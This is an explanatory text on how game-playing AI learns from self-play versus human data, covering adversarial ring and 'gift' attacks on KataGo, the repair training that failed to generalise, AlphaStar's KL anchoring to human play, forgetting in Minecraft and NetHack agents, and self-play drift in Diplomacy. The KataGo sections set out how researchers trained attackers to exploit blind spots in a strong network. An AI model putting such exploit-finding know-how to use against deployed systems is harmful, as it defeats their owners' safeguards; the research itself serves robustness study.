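In KataGo's later training, volunteers' computers play the self-play games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that since December 2022 a small share of these games have started from positions written by hand. The developers added the positions as a defence against the ring attack. They affect what the network practises but give it no human moves to copy, because it still learns to reproduce the choices of its own search. The same would be true of a game that started from a position in a human game record.

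### A ring of stones

In a simplified example of what goes wrong, KataGo's white stones fill all 16 points on the edge of a five-by-five square in the middle of the board. The stones connect to form a single string in the shape of a closed ring. Black, the attacker, has seven stones in the three-by-three area inside the ring, leaving only the centre and one corner empty. Outside, the ring touches 20 empty points, and beyond them Black's stones cut it off from the rest of White's position.

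Black needs 21 moves to capture the ring, because it must fill all the ring's liberties: the 20 points outside and the empty corner inside. White can end the danger in two moves, by playing in the empty corner and then in the centre. The second move captures the seven black stones and leaves the ring enough space to make two eyes, so Black can no longer capture it.

White has plenty of time to rescue the ring, and starting while it still has three liberties leaves one to spare. If White waits until it has only two, Black fills the last one before White can finish and captures the whole ring.

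In real games, the rings are larger and less regular than in the example, and the black group inside takes many shapes. But KataGo makes the same error of letting the number of liberties run down without reacting. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that it typically put its winning chances above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

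### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an attacking program against KataGo. The method resembles AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves in those games. When it looked ahead, it took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, so it searched for moves that work against KataGo rather than against good play in general.

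The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early version of KataGo and switched to stronger versions as it improved. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

Their first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the computer rules KataGo used. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when that could still change the result. A new attacker trained against this version learned to capture rings.

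The ring attacker used 600 visits per move in the tests. Visits are the usual measure of search in Go programs and correspond roughly to the simulations described earlier.

| KataGo's visits per move | Protection against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
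| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The attacker's 72 per cent win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 84 per cent, which is still more than half.

In the worked example with moves A and B, a longer search overcame a misleading prior because the value estimates were right, but here they are wrong. Most simulations stop while the ring is still on the board, and the value network rates that position as safe for White. More simulations mostly repeat the error unless they reach far enough ahead to include the capture. This probably explains why search reduces the attacker's win rate without bringing it near zero.

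The attacker is a poor Go player that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 days of processor time, which is 14 per cent of what the attacked KataGo network had needed but more than four times as much as KataGo's whole first run. The amount of computing required may help explain why people who had used KataGo since 2019 had apparently never found the weakness.

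### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other self-play programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a program that loses to amateurs would normally never beat either of these programs.

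The strategy transferred much better when a person used it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without help from a computer. On KGS, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would almost certainly let a professional beat any opponent.

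Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs differ in their details, so the weakness probably comes from something they share. The contrast with the attacking program suggests that the program had learned a strategy fitted to KataGo's replies, while Pelrine had understood the principle.

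### Defences that stopped only the old attack

The KataGo developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. In a run the size of KataGo's first, that would be about 3,400 games. This training worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it began winning again, still by capturing rings. Online players also discovered new ring positions, which the developers added to the training set. The share of such games grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng and colleagues tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024 and trained new attackers against them. These networks had at least twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network.

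| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring attacker, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

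The "gift" attacker, which doesn't use rings, reaches positions where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, apparently because KataGo predicts that it can take one back. KataGo can't recapture because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches longer.

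Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final KataGo still lost 42 per cent of its games to the last attacker with 65,536 visits per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games against the final version at 512 visits.

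In this experiment, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 visits per move, so it kept its old defences while it learned new ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. A learned behaviour can thus survive much further training if the examples that taught it stay in the data. An ordinary switch from human games to self-play removes those examples.

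### A different kind of network

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they processed the board neighbour by neighbour. Tian and colleagues suspected that this design caused ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders, which made it an obvious possible cause of KataGo's trouble with rings too. Wu had added components that pool information from the whole board, but these mostly give the network averages and maximum values and don't trace a string of stones.

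Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the weakness to ring attacks by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can use information from every other point within a single layer. The program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although the two architectures could in principle fail for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause.

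KataGo has since moved to transformers too. Its training site lists a new large network in April 2026 and the first official release with transformer support on 29 July. On 25 August, the developers announced that self-play would soon switch to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against the ring attack. The vision transformer result gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will fix the problem.

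### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional, beat KataGo two games to one in a match in Seoul in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap in every game, meaning he started with two black stones already on the board.

| Game | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Two stones | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | Two stones | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points |
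| 21 July | Two stones | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points |

The time limits also favoured the human player. Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, with 20 seconds per move and no computing during its opponent's turn. According to *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026), an online course on the match, the stones and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

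KataGo's unusual third move in the first game upset Shin Jin-seo's preparation. A small mistake at move 90 then forced a risky attack on White's stones in the centre, which failed. In the second game, Shin chose a long corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), 羊城晚报's report on that game, values the two stones at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, puts the opening lead in the third game at 18.5 points and describes a contest over territory without heavy fighting.

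Shin Jin-seo won twice, each time by less than his opening lead. KataGo gained about 13 points on him in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third. Margins are only a rough guide to strength, since a player who is ahead may give up points to keep the position simple, but these suggest that KataGo played better in both games it lost.

Three games are also too few to measure the gap precisely. Before the match, Shin Jin-seo had never won a practice game against the programs with two stones and had needed three to have a chance. A player with a one in three chance of winning each game would win at least two games out of three about a quarter of the time. With a one in ten chance, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so the practice record probably understated what Shin could do with five hours to think.

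PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* needs context, because Pelrine had already won most of a long run of games against a KataGo bot without any handicap. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo, the best player in the world, received two stones and won narrowly. Shin's match tested KataGo against someone trying to play good Go, while Pelrine's games tested it in one kind of position that it plays badly. Press accounts of the match describe Shin avoiding fights and protecting territory, which is nothing like the ring attack.

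The match also complicates the idea of a purely human style of play. The first 羊城晚报 article reports that Shin Jin-seo spends more than ten hours a day with AI programs and plays their recommended move 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent. Yet the headline of 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying that he won both games by playing his own Go instead of imitating AI.

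### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play can correct a mistake only if the opponent punishes it. In KataGo's training games, both sides use the same network. If that network rates White's ring as safe, White doesn't defend it and Black doesn't attack it, because Black's search finds the attack worthless. The ring survives to the end of the game, which reinforces the wrong estimate. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

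Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo adds random noise to the search prior. Wu noticed that this often failed to find good new moves, because the search would drop a move if the network's first estimate of it was poor. KataGo therefore guarantees every move it tries at least √(2 · P · N) simulations, where P is the move's prior including the noise and N is the total number of simulations. In a search of 1,000 simulations, a move with a prior of 1 per cent is guaranteed four or five.

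This exploration is enough to discover a strong move whose benefit appears within a few turns. It isn't enough for the ring in the example, where Black needs 21 moves and gains nothing until the last one, so a game would rarely reach the capture by chance. KataGo also removes the guaranteed simulations from the training target unless the search has found the move to be good, and it turns the noise off on turns with a shorter search.

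In the first repair, a few games in every ten thousand were enough to stop the original attacker, which suggests that a shortage of such positions was part of the problem. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why the later, larger repairs didn't work better. After nine rounds of training against ring attackers, KataGo still lost to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues note that humans would find these differences subtle and that they make little difference to how hard the position is to defend. Li and colleagues also found that defences small networks had learned on familiar shapes hardly carried over to new ones. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring with no liberties is captured.

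The network may misjudge loops because of how it counts liberties. If it estimates a string's safety by passing information from stone to stone, the information can travel around a closed ring back to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties more than once. An open chain of the same length would not cause this error. This hypothesis would fit KataGo's confidence that its rings are safe, but it has not been confirmed.

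Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. The repair training had changed the same channels in a similar way. This links the weakness to particular parts of the network but doesn't show what they compute. A faulty way of counting is also compatible with the self-play explanation, because it could survive only if the training games seldom exposed it.

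It is less clear whether human games would have helped. People can judge a ring they have never seen by following the string and counting its liberties. A network trained to imitate them would learn their moves but not that procedure, and it could learn about rings only from games that contain them. Such games are probably rare, since strong players seldom let an opponent surround a large group in this way without responding. After 2022, KataGo had many ring positions to learn from and still failed on new variations, so a handful of examples in human records would probably have helped less.

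Human knowledge did help in a narrower way, since people wrote the starting positions for the repair and kept finding new ones. To test directly whether human games help, researchers could train two programs of the same design, one starting from random weights and the other from a network trained on human games, and then train an attacker against each. If the attacker needed far more computation to beat the program with the human start, human data would have supplied something that self-play had missed. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. trained their attackers only against programs that had learned from self-play.

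Without that comparison, the ring attack is evidence of a skill that KataGo never acquired. Its main networks started from random weights, so self-play had no human skill to erase. Its earlier and later networks also had different weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker that beat the strongest network did poorly against a much earlier one from the same training history, while an attacker trained against that early network beat it but did poorly against the later ones. Even if the early network had defended its rings better, it would have learned to do so from self-play, so later training would have overwritten a skill that didn't come from people.

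## AlphaStar: human data kept throughout training

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then from games against versions of itself, as AlphaGo Master did. Unlike Master's, its training kept it close to human play throughout the second stage. DeepMind also published ratings for versions trained without some or all of the human data, including one that began by imitating people and then trained without that constraint. Those ratings are the closest published test of what happens to imitated play when a program then trains only to win.

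### Why self-play alone does badly at StarCraft

Each StarCraft player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. Both sides act at once, in real time. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough to spot them, so they rely heavily on scouting and guesswork.

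*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. A game takes thousands of actions over roughly ten minutes. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that an early decision about which units to build may matter only much later, when the armies meet.

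This makes good strategies hard to find by trial and error. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will handle aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them.

Strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes how a program that favours rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, without getting any better overall. It also forgets how to beat opponents it used to beat.

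### Three uses of human replays

AlphaStar's training first used human data for ordinary imitation learning. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent of the ratings, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting program, AlphaStar Supervised, was rated above 84 per cent of ranked human players on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

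The second was a penalty, a KL divergence, applied throughout reinforcement learning whenever AlphaStar's action probabilities departed from those of the imitation network. Vinyals and colleagues intended it to help exploration and keep the strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues later used a similar penalty during search to predict people's moves better.

The third way AlphaStar's training used human data was through a summary of a human game's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In training, AlphaStar often received a z from a randomly chosen human game, and extra rewards for building similar things in a similar order. Each type of extra reward applied with a probability of 25 per cent. In its games against people, AlphaStar had no z and chose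 its own strategy.

AlphaStar trained against a league of programs that all started from imitation. Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and against saved versions of every program in the league. Nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network's weights, so programs in the league kept facing strategies learned from people. KataGo's self-play had no comparable opponents trained to find its weaknesses.

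After 44 days of this training, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles across the whole league, defined as sets of three programs in which each won at least 70 per cent of its games against the next. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 contained only main agents.

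### Taking the human data away

Vinyals and colleagues trained five versions of AlphaStar in a simplified setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters, to measure what each use of human data contributed.

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
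| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies (z) | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603. The version without human data was therefore weaker than the very easy bot.

The most important comparison here is between reinforcement learning without the penalty, which reached 1,020, and with it, which reached 1,400. Both started from the imitation network, and they gained 84 and 464 points over imitation alone. The 380-point difference is large, but it implies a lower win rate than it would on AlphaGo's scale, where the stronger player would win about 90 per cent of games. The stronger player would win about 72 per cent under the formula Vinyals and colleagues give, and about 83 per cent under the approximation they print beside it.

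The unanchored version may have lost skills it had learned from people, or it may have improved at a few strategies while neglecting the rest. DeepMind favours the second explanation, because some strategies are easier to improve than others and plain reinforcement learning concentrates on them, making the others look worse than they are. The test would have exposed this neglect, since the opponents included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or an early switch to flying units. A program that had stopped practising against such strategies would lose to them even if it played its own very well.

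The ratings measure strength. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how often any of the five versions chose the same action as a human had, or how far each ended up from the imitation network. They could have plotted that distance for the anchored versions with little extra work, because the KL penalty requires computing it throughout training.

The runs were also short. Each covered 10¹⁰ steps, whereas a main agent in the full league processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or nearly 20 times as many. An unanchored version might have caught up with more training, though nothing in the results suggests it. The unanchored version also trained without the penalty from the start. DeepMind didn't publish an experiment that trained a program with the penalty and then removed it.

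### How human AlphaStar's play was

DeepMind made AlphaStar play under roughly human physical limits. It viewed the map through a movable camera, reacted with a delay, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Its speed can be compared with that of human players using the game's own count of effective actions per minute.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
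|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar acted slightly faster than people on average, but its peak speed was much lower. Vinyals and colleagues caution that action counts are hard to compare, since a computer can carry out a series of different actions with a precision that people can't match. Doubling AlphaStar's action limit lowered its rating in the simplified setting from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, possibly because AlphaStar put more effort into controlling individual units and less into learning varied strategies.

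The human data may also have discouraged some inhuman behaviour. AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only clumsily, but Vinyals and colleagues write that it didn't seem to exploit this "because of the human prior". If so, AlphaStar kept a human habit through 44 days of training to win. The paper gives no measurement to support this, and the KL penalty was still in force, so the habit could have depended on it.

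The professional player Dario Wünsch (TLO), a co-author of the paper, said that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman". He also found it more human-like that the program, with its limited camera, sometimes missed things when an opponent attacked in several places. Two other professionals commented on its strategies. Diego Schwimer (Kelazhur) said it had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own", which he attributed to the league, and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) also thought its strategies differed from those of human players. All three had advised the project and knew they were judging a program.

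AlphaStar's games on Battle.net were closer to a blind test, because opponents didn't know which account belonged to the program. But DeepMind used them to measure strength and didn't ask opponents whether they thought they were playing a person. The team ended its midpoint evaluation early because AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain how, so it is unclear whether its style of play gave it away.

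The evidence on diversity is stronger. During league training, the main agents became better at beating the 17 agents with fixed strategies, which they never met in training. In the simplified setting, a version trained by pure self-play reached nearly the same rating as one that also played against past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other. Both runs seem to have used all the human data, since the higher-rated one has the same rating as the last row of the table above. Training with human data apparently doesn't stop a program from getting worse at beating its earlier versions.

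### The same recipe on a smaller budget

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes an attempt at Tencent to reproduce AlphaStar, training at about a thirtieth of the speed. The team used one race (Zerg) and one map, started from a network trained on 309,571 human games, and kept a penalty for departing from that network's play. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, although its training data contained the full range of human strategies. Han and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration.

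This is less surprising given how a KL penalty adds up over a game. Suppose 5 per cent of human players choose an early attack and the program always does. The divergence at that decision, KL(program ‖ human), is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Once the attack is under way, the program can carry it out much as people do, for thousands of actions, with almost no further penalty. This kind of penalty is good at preventing actions that people never take but much weaker at preserving the mix of strategies they choose, which may be why AlphaStar gained another 140 points from z.

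Han and colleagues restored variety by further training six copies of the imitation network, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and starting exploiters from them. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they also penalized the main agent for moving away from its version of about 12 hours earlier, and it improved faster. The final program beat two players ranked Grandmaster, the game's highest league, by 7–0 and 4–1.

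A much smaller experiment also links the penalty to conventional play. For the bachelor's thesis *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), Opanowicz trained StarCraft programs on a single computer, first on human games and then against the game's built-in bots. Two versions had a KL penalty. A third had none but kept training to predict human actions during reinforcement learning. It developed the most unusual strategy, a rush with about ten basic infantry units at a time, and Opanowicz presumes this was because it had no penalty. But it also trained against a single easy opponent, while the other two faced a mixture, so a simple rush may have been enough to win.

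### OpenAI Five: shaped rewards instead of replays

OpenAI Five trained by self-play, without human replays, to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a "hero". It beat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of its online opponents. Like StarCraft, Dota 2 has hidden information and long games, so this is evidence that AI doesn't always need imitation to play a complex real-time game well.

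Human knowledge shaped OpenAI's Dota 2 program in other ways. OpenAI's programmers wrote rewards for it by hand, so it didn't have to learn everything from wins and losses. Opanowicz's StarCraft programs, for example, earned small rewards for collecting resources and destroying enemy units and buildings, in addition to the reward for the result. Vinyals and colleagues note that the Dota 2 games used simplified rules and a limited set of heroes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), some parts of the system, such as buying items, were hard-coded.

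Shaped rewards and human replays both help a program explore, but they influence play differently. A reward for collecting resources encourages the program to collect them without showing it how, whereas imitation also supplies the sequence of actions. OpenAI Five learned from shaped rewards instead of replays, so it had no human habits for self-play to overwrite. Any human-like play it showed came from its rewards, its hard-coded parts or convergence on strategies that people also use.

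### Skills lost before they are needed

Nobody seems to have repeated AlphaStar's human-data experiment in StarCraft since 2019. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) provides a large benchmark built from human games, but it compares ways of learning from a fixed set of recordings, so it has no self-play stage. The best later evidence on how reinforcement learning affects imitated skills comes from other games.

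Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network at OpenAI on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making things from them. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes many steps, and rewarded it for each item along the way. A network starting from random weights earned almost no reward. The best human-trained network, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting policy, reached a reward of 25 and made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes, and the network obtained only the earliest items, such as logs and planks.

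Baker and colleagues think the network lost its later skills while it was still learning to exploit the early ones. It had seen people use a pickaxe and a furnace, but it got no reward for using them until it had mastered the earlier skills. The researchers inferred this loss from the stalled progress and didn't measure it directly.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of imitated behaviour in the dungeon game NetHack. The starting network had learned to copy AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, so the experiment is about imitated behaviour, not human behaviour specifically. The network scored about 5,000 points and rarely got beyond the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, and it didn't recover. To see why, the researchers repeatedly tested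 it from positions that AutoAscend had reached deeper in the dungeon. Its play there deteriorated while it trained almost entirely on the first level, because the same weights govern both. With a KL penalty for departing from the starting network's behaviour, the score rose above 10,000.

The penalty's effect depends on which positions it is applied to. Wołczyk and colleagues tried one version that compares the two policies in positions the program reaches in its current games, and another that uses stored positions from its original training. The first scored higher in NetHack, but it did little to preserve the program's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because the program seldom got that far early in training. The second preserved the skill because the stored positions kept the program practicing the puzzle.

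AlphaStar's penalty is of the first type, because it compares policies during the program's own games. It would therefore have done little to preserve human responses to situations that AlphaStar no longer met, so preserving them would have depended in large part on the varied opponents in the league.

Wołczyk and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on a four-part task after it had learned only the last two parts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it forgot those parts while learning the first two, then relearned them differently. Even after the robot could again push an object around a wall, the network gave the original actions lower probabilities than before. Measuring only success at the start and end of training would not have revealed that the original behaviour had disappeared. Similarly, a self-play program could give up a human opening and later rediscover it, but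 play it differently.

In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), reinforcement learning left most of the weights in OpenAI's Minecraft network unchanged, training only some small added modules and the part that estimates future reward. The KL penalty was still important early on. It shrank by 0.1 per cent at each iteration, halving about every 700 iterations, so that the program could eventually depart from its human starting point. Measuring how often such a program still chooses human actions as the penalty fades would come close to the missing experiment of removing an anchor to human play.

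Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than other kinds of further training. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on new examples. With both methods, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance with a smaller divergence, which *RL's Razor* attributes to training on the model's own outputs. AlphaStar and the Minecraft network also learned from their own behaviour but still forgot skills. A likely reason is that their later skills depended on a long chain of earlier ones, and the later skills got no practice in the meantime.

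## Diplomacy and simulated driving: self-play agents that must work with people

Chess, Go and one-on-one StarCraft have two opposing sides, so a program loses nothing when it stops playing like a person, as long as its new moves are good. In the board game Diplomacy and in traffic, the value of a move depends partly on what other people expect, so a program that does very well among copies of itself can still do badly among people. Researchers in both areas have measured how far self-play drifts from human behaviour and how well training a program to stay close to human behaviour prevents that drift.

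### Why two-player contests are a special case

A game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses always cancel out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker to this guarantee.

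Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. If two training runs reach different ones, neither loses on average to the other or to people. Only an exact equilibrium guarantees this, though, and KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a very strong program can be far from one.

The guarantee no longer holds when players have interests in common. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road in a place with no traffic rules. They pass safely if both drivers keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they collide. Both conventions are equilibria, so a program trained by self-play could settle on either and always pass itself safely. If it settled on the left where people keep right, it would crash every time it met a human driver, and nothing in its training would have revealed the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example that programs that learned to cooperate over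 an open communication channel, without human data, would almost certainly not end up using English.

Games with more than two players can have the same problem even when they are zero-sum, because some players gain by allying against the rest. Self-play still worked in six-player poker, where players have little to coordinate.

### DORA: strong with two players, isolated with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and a player who holds 18 wins. Every turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Support counts only if it exactly matches the order it is meant to help, so allies have to guess each other's intentions correctly. In the "no-press" version,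 players can't talk and can signal only through their orders.

If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh each, or 14.3 per cent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, from random weights without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA's policy network proposes a short list of candidates for each player. Its value network scores the positions that would follow, and an algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. Training then moves both networks towards the result, much as AlphaZero learns from its tree search. To find moves the policy network misses, DORA also takes good candidates, changes the orders of units around a random place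 on the map, and keeps a variant if it does better.

DORA's first test was a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It played 26 games against top players of that version, who could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. But a program trained to beat DORA won 90.5 per cent of its games against it.

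In seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers had one program play with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The third program in the table started from networks trained on human games and then learned from self-play.

| Lone program | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start programs |
|---|---|---|---|
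| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (different training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-start program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Any other agent that played against six copies of DORA scored almost nothing, but a single DORA among six SearchBots scored less than an equal share. Even when two DORAs were trained in the same way from different random seeds, a single copy of each scored only 3.2 and 7.5 per cent among six copies of the other. AlphaZero's runs split between two replies to the Ruy Lopez, but this probably did little harm to either side. In Diplomacy, a similar split means that players' support orders don't match and their alliances fail.

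Seven-player DORA may also have been a weaker player. Its developers used a smaller network and more approximations than in the two-player game, and three Diplomacy experts who later reviewed its games criticized its tactics as well as its cooperation. But weak play alone wouldn't explain why six copies beat outsiders so heavily. The better explanation is that the copies' orders fit with each other's but not with an outsider's.

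DORA also plays unlike people. Jacob and colleagues found that it matched 29.1 per cent of the orders people gave to individual units, compared with 37.8 per cent for the human-start program.

### Self-play from a human start, with the moves counted

The human-start program reached 36.3 per cent partly because its developers limited how much self-play could change it. They got the best results when they kept the human-trained policy network fixed as the source of candidate moves and stopped training early. Only the value network's learning affected the self-play games, so the program always chose among orders that a person might plausibly give.

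For the 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained this program and also trained a version without the protection, called DNVI. Both of DNVI's networks started from human games, and self-play then updated them freely. The researchers repeatedly tested DNVI's policy network on about 630 human games kept out of its training. As self-play went on, the network's predictions moved further from the orders people had given.

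This is more direct evidence of overwriting than AlphaStar's ratings, which measured only strength. DNVI's network learned to predict human orders before self-play began, and the test measured its moves without search, so search can't have hidden human habits that remained in the weights.

As its match rate fell, DNVI probably lost some habits that were useful for playing with human-like partners, as well as any human mistakes. In games against a mixed group of other programs, most of them built on human data, DNVI averaged 15 per cent and the protected version 20 per cent. DORA, which was not first trained on human play, averaged 13 per cent. If self-play had removed only mistakes, DNVI should have done at least as well as the protected version.

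An earlier program fits this account. Jacob and colleagues report that researchers in 2019 trained a Diplomacy network on human games, but its cooperation with other players broke down when they continued training it by reinforcement learning.

### A formula for staying close to people

Jacob and colleagues addressed the problem during search. Each player in their calculation tries to maximize its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from the human policy. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty. The policy that achieves this best gives each action a the probability

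p(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a network trained to imitate people assigns to action a, Q(a) is the action's expected score, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At the best policy, Q(a) − λ · ln(p(a)/h(a)) must be the same for every action, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Rearranging this equality gives the formula.

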